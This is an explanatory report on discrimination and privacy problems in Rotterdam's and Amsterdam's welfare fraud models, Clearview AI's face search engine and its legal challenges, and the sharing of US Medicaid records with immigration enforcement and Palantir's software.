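Privacy law makes it difficult for an agency to check whether it discriminates, because ethnic origin is special category data and the GDPR restricts its collection even for that purpose. The regulator fined the tax authority for storing second nationalities, and the authority finished deleting them in June 2020. Without some record of people's origins, though, nobody could have calculated the odds ratios that Equinet published.

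The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, offers a partial solution. It lets developers of high-risk systems process special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. A separate body, such as a statistics office, could also hold the data and return only totals for each group. Both solutions require people to trust the state with information it has already misused, and some of the people most at risk of discrimination have the most reason to refuse.

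### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, used 315 variables, including age, sex, neighbourhood, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance.

Lighthouse Reports published a reconstruction of the system in March 2023. The city had supplied the model and its code but refused to share the training data. It then sent charts of the data in a file that accidentally included the underlying records, without names or postcodes. The journalists' test of the system depended on these records, which they kept, arguing that the public interest justified it.

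To measure the effect of one trait, they made two copies of the records and changed only that trait, for example making everyone a woman in one copy and a man in the other. They ran both copies through the model and counted how many people in each scored above the threshold for the riskiest tenth. They also changed several traits together to create typical profiles.

| Comparison | How much more often the model flagged the people named first |
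|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times as often |
| Poor and good Dutch | 2.2 times as often |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times as often |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times as often |

About 20 variables concerned language. Poor Dutch is an imperfect proxy for ethnicity, but people of non-Western migrant background make up 51% of those on municipal benefits nationally. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination. Rotterdam eventually agreed that these variables were unacceptable. The city changed its selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model.

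The model was not very useful either. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better than random selection at finding violations. In random checks, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, often unintentionally. If the improvement applied to that rate, around 315 of every 1,000 people selected would have broken a rule, compared with 210 in a random sample. The other 685 would have been investigated, sometimes with a search of their home, even though they had broken no rule.

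The training data was part of the problem. Young people received the highest scores, but the data contained only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880. Some records also came from investigations aimed at particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

Lighthouse Reports could not test whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others, because the city withheld the results of past investigations on privacy grounds. The experiment therefore measured differences in the model's risk scores, but not whether they matched real differences in how often people broke the rules. Some of its subjects were also unrealistic, because changing one trait can create unlikely combinations, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler.

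### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, assessed whether a new welfare application deserved investigation, using 15 variables such as income, assets, housing and previous benefits. None of them stated a person's sex, nationality or ethnicity. The city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect, and consulted welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

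The journalists got a better view of Amsterdam's system than of Rotterdam's. The GDPR prevented the city from sharing individual results, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. This protects applicants' privacy but requires trust in the city, which couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports explains the analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Its partner MIT Technology Review published the story in June 2025 as Guo and Geiger's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

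The first version was biased against applicants without Dutch nationality on most measures, but not on all of them.

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

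Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to be flagged. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. Both happened because staff considered a smaller share of Dutch applications worth investigating, about 47% compared with 60% for others, as the figures in the table imply. When these rates differ, no imperfect model can equalise every measure of error at once, so somebody has to choose which measure to prioritise. The difference in rates may come from past prejudice, because the training labels were caseworkers' judgements.

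Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It retrained the model after giving more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the others. This removed most of the gap between nationalities but widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

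The city then used the model on real applications from June to August 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. The number of investigations rose partly because staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas the city's ordinary process flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the reversal of the bias would have remained unexplained. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the pilot.

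### The case for risk models

No agency can investigate everyone, and random selection wastes most checks on honest claimants. In the example of 100,000 claims, 5,900 random checks would find about 118 frauds, while the model would find 1,000. Finding 1,000 at random would mean checking 50,000 families, 49,000 of them honest. Early checks can also help the people being investigated. Rotterdam argues that the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more unpleasant the outcome for the resident.

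The alternative to a risk model is often selection by officials, who are also biased. Before Smart Check, Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men. They appear to have wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones, so on this measure they did not show the prejudice against foreigners that the model was built to correct. The Dutch CAF team had the opposite record. Human bias is also harder to measure, because nobody can rerun an official's decisions with every claimant's sex changed, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model.

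Amsterdam made these arguments in its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, claiming that the model treated groups more equally than staff did and chose cases better. The pilot did not confirm this. A model deserves the benefit of the doubt only if the agency keeps comparing it with a random sample to see how common mistakes are in each group, and if a wrong flag does people little harm. The tax authority's model did not meet the second condition, even if its predictions were good.

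### Rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A contract, explicit consent or national law can justify an exception, but safeguards are required. Dutch law allows public bodies to make some automated decisions, but not those based on profiling.

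An agency can try to avoid Article 22 by having an official make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely people were to repay, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

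Under this test, the Dutch model is a borderline case. Staff reviewed the documents before deciding on a claim, so the score did not decide whether a parent got the benefit. But it could determine whose payment the authority held back, and a delay may well have a significant effect on a family that can't pay for childcare without the benefit. A check by someone who doesn't know why the model flagged a claim is also weak protection.

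In August 2025, the Dutch regulator asked the tax authority for a plan to test its current selection tools against Article 22 (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The authority submitted the plan by the December deadline, and the regulator assessed it in February 2026 (*Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026). In May, NL Times reported that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

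People also have a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, how her data had led to the result. A formula is not enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose. The court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. If Dutch parents had been able to get such an explanation, a parent without Dutch citizenship might have learned that the same claim from a Dutch citizen would have received a lower risk score.

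Under the AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess entitlement to essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, are high-risk. Developers will have to examine training data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, and people affected by a decision will be able to ask what part the system played. The Act's exemption for preparatory work does not cover profiling, even if a tool only picks claims for checking. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities are already using by then have until August 2030 to comply.

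## Clearview AI's face search engine

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied billions of photographs from the internet, and its database can include anyone whose face appears on a public web page. It sells police forces a search engine that takes a picture of a stranger and finds other pictures of the same person. Regulators and courts in several countries have found its practices illegal, but the company has kept growing.

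### From a photograph to a list of links

Two court rulings outline how Clearview's system works: the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) in the UK and the Seventh Circuit's *In re* (2026) in the United States. The company does most of the work before anyone runs a search.

1. Crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, look for pictures of faces. They copy each one and record where they found it.
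2. Software locates the face in the picture, then crops and straightens it.
3. A neural network converts the face into a list of numbers called a vector.
4. A police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person. The software converts that face in the same way, finds the stored vectors closest to it and shows the officer the matching pictures, with links to the pages they came from.

Developers train such a network on many photographs of the same people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person give similar numbers. The software can treat each vector as a point and measure the distance between points. Real vectors usually have several hundred numbers, but suppose they had only three, and the officer's picture gave (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). A stored picture with (0.3, 0.7, 0.1) is 0.1 away, and one with (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) is 0.94 away, so the first ranks higher.

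The software does not need to store people's names, because the pages it links to usually include them. Those pages can also reveal a person's friends, religion or politics, depending on where the pictures appeared.

The database has grown quickly, although the figures come from Clearview itself.

| Date | Images |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 3 billion |
| March 2022 | 20 billion |
| November 2023 | 40 billion |
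| June 2024 | 50 billion |
| February 2026 | More than 60 billion |
| Late 2026 | More than 70 billion |

Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, gives the latest figure. The company has missed its target. IAPP's *Clearview AI tells investors it could have 100B facial images* (2022) reports that it expected to have 100 billion images within a year and wanted "almost everyone in the world" to be identifiable.

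Clearview's early customers included Walmart and the National Basketball Association, according to Fortune (2020). It now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. In 2022 it claimed to have 3,100 US police clients, including the FBI (IAPP, 2022). Police had run 2 million searches by June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. US immigration and border agencies are also customers. In Ukraine, 18 government agencies have used Clearview to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*.

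### The arithmetic of false matches

Face recognition software sometimes matches pictures of two different people. The expected number of false matches in a search is the rate of such errors multiplied by the number of images searched.

| Images searched | False matches at one in a million | False matches at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 12 | 0.012 |
| 50 billion | 50,000 | 50 |
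| 70 billion | 70,000 | 70 |

An error rate that would be excellent for unlocking a phone therefore produces many false suspects in a search of 70 billion images. That is about nine images for every person on Earth, so the 70,000 false matches might show several thousand lookalikes. The formula also assumes that every picture of someone else is equally likely to match, but a picture of the suspect's sister is far more likely to match than one of a stranger.

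Ranking the search results deals with most lookalikes. The officer looks at the closest results, and if the suspect is in the database, the suspect's own pictures should rank above the lookalikes'. But the list has a top entry even when the suspect is not in the database, and the larger the database, the more closely that entry will resemble the suspect.

Suppose police search for 1,000 people, of whom 800 are in the database, and the software ranks the right person first for 95% of those 800. That gives 760 correct top results. In the other 240 searches, the software ranks an innocent person first, so 24% of the top results are wrong.

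A threshold reduces the share of wrong results by hiding any result that is not similar enough. If it removed 90% of the wrong top results and 10% of the correct ones, 684 correct results and 24 wrong ones would remain, so about 3% of the remaining results would be wrong. The other 292 searches would return nothing. Police lose leads this way, especially from blurred pictures, so they have a reason to prefer a low threshold.

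### What the NIST tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software that developers submit. Clearview advertises that in these tests its software picked the right person out of 12 million mugshots 99.85% of the time. This is good evidence that the software is among the better ones, but it does not measure the error rate of police searches.

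Clearview's database is more than 5,800 times as large as that mugshot collection, and the mugshots are clearer than most stills from a shop's security camera. The 99.85% figure covers only searches for people who were in the collection. In the example above, most of the errors came from searches for people who were not in it.

False matches are also more common for some groups than others. In a 2019 study of software from many developers, NIST found that some programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces when comparing two pictures. In searches of a large collection, African American women had the highest rates of false matches, although some of the most accurate programs showed little difference between groups. The study did not cover Clearview, which had not yet submitted its software. If Clearview's false match rate were ten times as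 high for one group, a search for a member of that group would return 700,000 false matches instead of 70,000 at the same threshold.

NIST's tests don't include the officers who review the software's results. A brief by the defence lawyers' association NACDL cites an experiment by the psychologist David White and colleagues, who asked people to find a face in lists of candidates that software had picked from passport photographs. Participants made mistakes more than half the time, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. The task is hard because the software has already removed everyone who looks obviously different.

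### Wrongful arrests

In June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union counted 15 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). Only some of the known cases involved Clearview.

| Person arrested | Place and date | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Detroit, 2020 | A Michigan police system |
| Randal Reid | Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant, 2022 | Clearview |
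| A homeless man | Miami, 2023 | Clearview |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, 2024 | A system run by the Pinellas County sheriff |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | On a Kentucky detective's case, 2024 | Not named |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, on a North Dakota warrant, 2025 | Clearview |

Lipps, a 49-year-old grandmother, was looking after four young children when US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025, according to A&E (2026). Someone had used fake identity documents to defraud banks in North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. Police in West Fargo ran the picture from a fake ID through Clearview, which returned somebody who looked like her. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that a detective in neighbouring Fargo then compared security footage with her driving licence and social media pictures. She spent more than five months in custody.

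The detective checked the match, but by comparing faces, as the software had done. If software selects someone because she resembles the suspect, a second look at her face will confirm the resemblance. Evidence of where she was on the dates of the frauds would have been better. Fargo's police chief first defended the investigation and then admitted mistakes. He also told reporters that senior officers had not known about West Fargo's software and had since prohibited its use, according to KQ2. MPR News (2026) treated his admission as an apology, though a week later Reason's headline said that the police had refused to apologise to her.

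Witnesses can make the same mistake. A restaurant worker picked Dillon's photograph out of a set, but the software had selected his because he looked like the suspect, and the others showed random people. Police did not tell the court that he lived five hours away, or that an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer.

The ACLU's count of fifteen arrests is small compared with the 2 million searches on Clearview alone, but it could include only cases that became public. Its list of states also omitted Kentucky, so it seems to have missed Osorio's case. Defendants often don't learn that police used face recognition. A wrong match can also do harm without an arrest. ID Tech's *Clearview AI* describes a search that returned pictures of a different man and his family, which US officials then linked to the wrong person in Homeland Security databases.

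Courts have begun to object to arrests and searches that depend on a face recognition match. In a Cleveland murder case, a judge threw out the main evidence because police had obtained a search warrant based on a Clearview result, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can't obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*. The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* notes that the detective had concealed the use of the software, and that Clearview warned on its website that its results are not admissible in court. Prosecutors appealed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, holding that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

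### The case for a search engine of public faces

Clearview argues that it uses only photographs that anyone can see, that collecting and analysing public information is free speech under the US constitution, and that its searches solve crimes.

The district judge in the American class action against Clearview noted that its database had helped to solve crimes and clear people of false accusations. One of those people was Andrew Conlyn, whom Florida prosecutors had charged with killing his friend in a car crash. Conlyn said he had been the passenger. His lawyer used Clearview to find a passer-by who had pulled Conlyn from the passenger side, and prosecutors dropped the case.

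The free speech argument has failed so far in Illinois. In 2021, a state judge hearing the ACLU's lawsuit against Clearview accepted that the constitution gave some protection to making face vectors from public pictures, but held that the state could still require consent.

Even when photographs are public, a face search can link them and reveal more than each shows alone. Suppose a charity posts a picture of its sponsored walk for epilepsy research, with Anna Weber in the crowd and no names. Her employer's website has her portrait and name. Each picture is harmless on its own, and a stranger who saw the first wouldn't know who she was. But someone who photographs her on a train and runs a search gets both, and so learns her name, her workplace and probably her illness. Under contextual integrity, this breaks the norms under which the charity and the employer published the pictures. She may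 have agreed to appear in both without agreeing that a stranger could look her up by her face. She also can't change her face the way she could change a leaked password.

404 Media reports that Clearview, besides collecting public pictures, tried to buy Social Security numbers and mugshots for its database, but the deal collapsed. According to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, in September 2026 the company was testing a tool that takes a face match and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates. If the match is wrong, the police get a file on an innocent person, and the detail in it may make the match look more convincing.

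### Chilling effects

Face search may also affect people the police never look for. If anyone in a picture of a crowd can be named later, some people may avoid protests, places of worship or clinics. Miami police used Clearview in 2020 to identify a woman accused of throwing rocks at officers during a protest, and they could have used it to identify anyone standing next to her.

There is some evidence that surveillance changes behaviour. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell abruptly after Edward Snowden revealed US internet surveillance in June 2013. Penney measured what people did, but he studied reading at home. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live face recognition. The survey is more relevant to Clearview, but people often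 predict their own behaviour badly, and live cameras with signs beside them are easier to avoid than a search of old photographs.

Neither study is about Clearview. It probably deters people less for now, because it can't deter those who don't know about it. But it would be harder to avoid, because people who stay away from the police can still appear in pictures their friends post.

### European fines and the UK appeals

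In 2021, the London campaign group Privacy International and others complained about Clearview in five countries. Regulators in all five found Clearview's conduct illegal, according to Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law*. Clearview had no consent or other valid basis under the GDPR for processing people's biometric data.

| Country | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
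| Greece | €20 million | 2022 |
| France | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for ignoring the order | 2022 and 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | 2024 |
| UK | £7.5 million, under appeal | 2022 |

The four EU penalties total €95.7 million, nearly half of Clearview's $225 million valuation in January 2024. There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company has no office in the EU, and American courts generally do not enforce other governments' fines. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová calls the case a test of how Europe enforces the GDPR and says it is going badly.

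Regulators have more power over Clearview's customers in their own jurisdictions than over the company itself. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face consequences if they travelled to Europe.

In the UK, Clearview did contest the penalty, and the courts have been considering whether British law applies to the company. That depends partly on whether its processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour. In 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the tribunal considered outside the law's scope. The Upper Tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026.

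Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three questions, relying on Privacy International's written argument:

- Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour?
- If not, does its processing relate to monitoring by its customers?
- If it does, is Clearview exempt because those customers are foreign states?

A yes to the first question would end the appeal, so Clearview must win on that question and at least one of the others. It says that it only matches pictures and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). But a search can return years of dated pictures showing where someone went and with whom, which is hard to distinguish from monitoring. Privacy International says that if Clearview wins, states could hand intrusive work to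 companies that no privacy law covers. No judgment had been reported by the end of November.

Even if Clearview lost the case for good, the ICO would face the same problem as its EU counterparts in collecting money from a company in New York. In Canada, courts in Quebec and British Columbia ruled against Clearview in 2026, and Alberta's Court of Appeal has since done the same (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*).

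### Illinois and the stake in the company

American law has changed Clearview's business more, mainly through the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face. People can sue without a regulator's help, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. A database of a million Illinois residents could therefore cost a company at least $1 billion in damages.

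Clearview settled the ACLU's case under this law in May 2022. It agreed to a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most private companies access, and to an opt-out for Illinois residents. It has since extended the opt-out to some other states, including California and Virginia. People who opt out have to send Clearview a photograph of themselves so that it can find the pictures to hide.

A separate class action, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database, led to an unusual settlement. According to the retired judge who mediated, Clearview could not afford to pay even tens of millions of dollars. The class's lawyers accepted a payment equivalent to 23% of the company, which the class would receive if Clearview was sold or listed on the stock market. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake, or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's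 approval, if he did so by 30 September 2027. The stake was worth about $51.75 million at the company's 2024 valuation.

Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. If 200,000 people claimed in Illinois, 300,000 in the other three states and 500,000 elsewhere, there would be 4 million shares. Before lawyers' fees, someone in Illinois would receive about $129 and someone in Ohio about $13.

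None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four who did. Two members of the nationwide class, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported them, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that the states objected that nothing in the deal would stop Clearview from using people's faces, and wanted at least a nationwide opt-out. The deal would also pay the victims more if Clearview had more success continuing the practices they had sued over.

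The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the settlement's approval on 13 July 2026 because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share. The judges accepted the lack of an order against Clearview, because they thought getting one would almost certainly have required a trial, which the class might have lost and which could have used up the company's money. They also accepted payment through a stake, because the alternative was probably bankruptcy.

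The judges were realistic about the money, but bankruptcy is worse for people who want compensation than for people who want the searches to stop. Some of the original representatives' lawyers had proposed bankrupting Clearview by continuing to litigate, which might have closed the service or put the database up for sale.

The case is back before the district court in Illinois. The two sides can negotiate again, with separate representatives for the nationwide class, or prepare for trial. If they propose a similar deal, the judge will have to examine Clearview's finances herself. Meanwhile, Clearview can keep selling searches to the police.

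## US Medicaid records in immigration enforcement

US immigration officers often know the name of someone they want to deport but not their current address. In 2025 the Trump administration began looking for addresses in the records of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which covers more than 78 million people. The government had promised patients for years that it would not do this. A federal judge has since ruled that it may do so within limits, which officials have repeatedly broken.

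### Why the records include people without legal status

States run Medicaid, share its cost with the federal government, and send patients' records to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the federal health department, HHS. Immigrants who are in the country unlawfully can't enrol in the full federal programme, but it pays for their emergency treatment, so CMS can hold records on them. Some states also insure these immigrants with state money and have sent CMS those records.

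Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had a policy from 2013 of not using Medicaid information to find people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) told immigrant families on a government website that it wouldn't use their immigration status for enforcement, and told patients generally that it would use their data only to run its health programmes.

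### The transfer, the agreement and the lawsuit

On 10 June 2025 HHS officials instructed CMS to transfer patients' data to DHS, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. The files held the names, addresses and immigration status of millions of people in California, Illinois, Washington state and the District of Columbia. HHS officials said the transfer was meant to find people enrolled improperly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

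A July agreement between CMS and ICE gave a different purpose for sharing the data, which was to give ICE "identity and location information" on foreign nationals it had identified. Neither agency announced the agreement, which the Associated Press (2025) obtained. Some CMS officials had questioned whether the sharing was legal.

Twenty states sued on 1 July. On 12 August Judge Vince Chhabria barred HHS from sharing those states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement and barred DHS from using the data it already had. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he wrote that CMS appeared to have given ICE access to everything it held on every patient, including citizens. He objected that the agencies had dropped a long-standing policy without considering the effect on Medicaid,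 whether addresses alone would be enough, or how far patients had relied on the old assurances. US administrative law requires agencies to give reasons for such a change. Chhabria did not find that sharing the data was unlawful in itself.

The injunction therefore lasted only until the agencies had given their reasons. Chhabria extended it to Kentucky and Wisconsin in September, bringing the number of protected states to 22. ICE withdrew its 2013 policy in October, and CMS published its reasons in the Federal Register (2025) on 25 November. The states asked for a new injunction, which the court granted in part.

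### What the judge allowed

In December, Chhabria issued a second order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It let CMS give ICE the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully. He continued to block the sharing of all other data from the 22 states, including medical details, which he found it hard to imagine ICE needing. If CMS could not separate the permitted data from the rest, it could not share either.

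The case turned on several federal laws that point in different directions.

| Law | What it provides | Its effect, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and Nationality Act, in a provision from 1952 | Federal agencies must give immigration authorities, on request, information on the identity and location of foreign nationals | CMS has to hand over basic details |
| Homeland Security Act of 2002 | DHS has access to other agencies' information relevant to its work | Supports the same conclusion |
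| Privacy Act of 1974 | Agencies need a person's written consent to disclose their records, with exceptions | Does not cover people in the country unlawfully |
| HIPAA rules | Health programmes must protect patients' information, with exceptions for law enforcement | Do not block the sharing of basic details |
| Social Security Act | Limits disclosure of Medicaid data, except where federal law provides for it | The laws of 1952 and 2002 provide for it |

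The Privacy Act is the main law on how federal agencies handle personal records, but it protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents (green card holders), so the people ICE most wants to find have no rights under it. Even for citizens, an agency can release records without consent for a law enforcement activity if the head of the requesting agency asks in writing and specifies which portion it needs and why. A request for the whole Medicaid database would fit that exception badly, because the exception is meant for requests for particular records.

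The states also argued that the Social Security Act required CMS to have both a regulation and another law before disclosing data. The Act forbids disclosure "except" as the agency's own regulations prescribe "and except" as other federal law provides. Chhabria replied that, on that reading, CMS could defeat an order from Congress by never writing the regulation.

CMS argued in its notice that reliance on its earlier assurances deserved "little to no weight" because the statutes had long made it clear to the public that immigration authorities could obtain this information. This is a weak answer to someone who read a government website before taking a sick child to hospital, since few patients check such assurances against a 1952 statute. In August Chhabria had treated the assurances as a reason to require the agencies to explain themselves, while doubting that CMS could have kept them against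 DHS's wishes. In December he accepted the explanation, although he called the documents "hardly masterpieces", so the assurances gained patients about four months of protection.

The injunction protects only data from the states that sued. If Anna Weber, in Ohio, were on Medicaid, it would not cover her records.

### Filtering a database that was not built for it

To obey the December order, CMS has to identify people who are in the country unlawfully. States record immigration status to decide who qualifies for which benefits, and their categories don't match those in the order. *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, explains that the data group undocumented people with some lawfully present immigrants who are also eligible only for emergency Medicaid. KFF was describing the version of the data that researchers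 receive, and CMS may hold more detail. The records also lag behind changes in status, so someone listed without status may have since gained it.

On 7 January 2026, nine days after the order, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, many of them in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. The states spent more than two months asking the government which people it considered to be living in the country unlawfully. The replies appear in the Plaintiff States' *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026). Government lawyers wrote in February that having a green card did not settle whether someone was in the country lawfully, because green card holders could be deported after committing a crime. They later explained that CMS had sent data on everyone its database listed as a non-citizen.

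ICE offered to filter the file itself and keep only people whose immigration cases had ended in a final removal order. That test is clearer than anything in the Medicaid records, and it would have limited ICE's use of the data to people it was already entitled to deport. But ICE would first have received everyone else's data, which the court order prohibited.

At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). Chhabria warned that the government could lose the data altogether if it was careless in sharing it, and in late May he temporarily stopped the sharing. More mistakes came to light in July, according to *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026). CMS had sent ICE the January file again while trying to share data from other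 states. ICE deleted it, then searched more widely and found that about six users still had the original. An ICE official told the court that nobody had used the re-sent file for law enforcement, but that he could not be sure a search would find every variation of the data.

The Justice Department asked Chhabria to widen his order to potentially cover everyone without a permanent right to stay. On 3 September he ruled instead that the government could not use the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was sceptical about including people with temporary protection, such as those brought to the country as children, and told the two sides to negotiate. No later ruling had been reported by early December, and the final list of whose data the government may use remains unsettled.

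### What Palantir's software adds

ICE had passed the January file to Palantir, a data analysis company, in a Microsoft Teams chat. When the states asked the government how it had made sure that contractors no longer had the data, the government said the file had been deleted from the chat. It also produced a transcript in which ICE staff appeared to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset, according to *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, an updated version of the same report.

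Palantir makes an app for ICE called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). 404 Media's *'ELITE'* described the app in January 2026, based on internal ICE material and an official's testimony. The app maps possible deportation targets, opens a file on each one and shows a "confidence score" for the person's current address. The score draws on data from HHS and other agencies, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

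A single Medicaid record shows an officer where someone lived when they enrolled. It is more useful when software compares it with other records. Suppose that in January 2026 ICE is looking for Luis, a fictional man with a final removal order. Agencies hold three different addresses for him, and one in five people in his position moves each year.

| Source of the address | Date recorded | Chance he still lives there |
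|---|---|---|
| Immigration court file | January 2019 | 21% |
| Tax return | January 2024 | 64% |
| Medicaid enrolment | January 2025 | 80% |

Each figure is 0.8 raised to the power of the number of years that have passed. Palantir's method may be quite different, but any sensible score would favour recent records, and health insurance gives people a reason to keep their address up to date. An officer with only the court file would probably go to the wrong home. ICE can fairly argue that better addresses mean fewer such visits. Even so, if officers went to 1,000 addresses that each had an 80% chance of being right, about 200 would be wrong. A score based on the age of the record would also miss cases where the software has joined the records of two men with the same name.

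The map shows officers where many possible targets live close together, information that no single agency's records contain. 404 Media reports that ICE uses it to choose places to raid. People who appear in no file may then encounter immigration officers because they live nearby.

Little of what ELITE does needs AI in the strict sense of a model that learns from examples. Software has long been able to match, filter and map records. The confidence score would be AI if Palantir had trained a model on past visits to predict which addresses were correct, but a fixed rule based on each record's source and age could also produce a score. Which method ELITE uses is unconfirmed, and neither Palantir nor DHS answered questions from Fortune (2026) about how ICE uses the tool. There is a stronger case for calling ImmigrationOS, a separate Palantir product, AI. Fortune describes it as an AI platform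 to "track immigrants' movements", and Palantir is building it under a $30 million contract that runs to 2027.

It is also unclear how much Medicaid data has reached officers through ELITE. Government lawyers told the states in February and March that the data CMS had sent since the injunction was not in any system that officers use, and that ICE had not used it in operations. 404 Media's account could still be true, because the lawyers' assurance didn't cover data that ICE could have had from the June 2025 transfer, from states outside the lawsuit or from other HHS programmes. The National Health Law Program (2026), a legal advocacy group, said in a lawsuit seeking government records that HHS had never disclosed the full scope of what it shared.

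### Other agencies' databases

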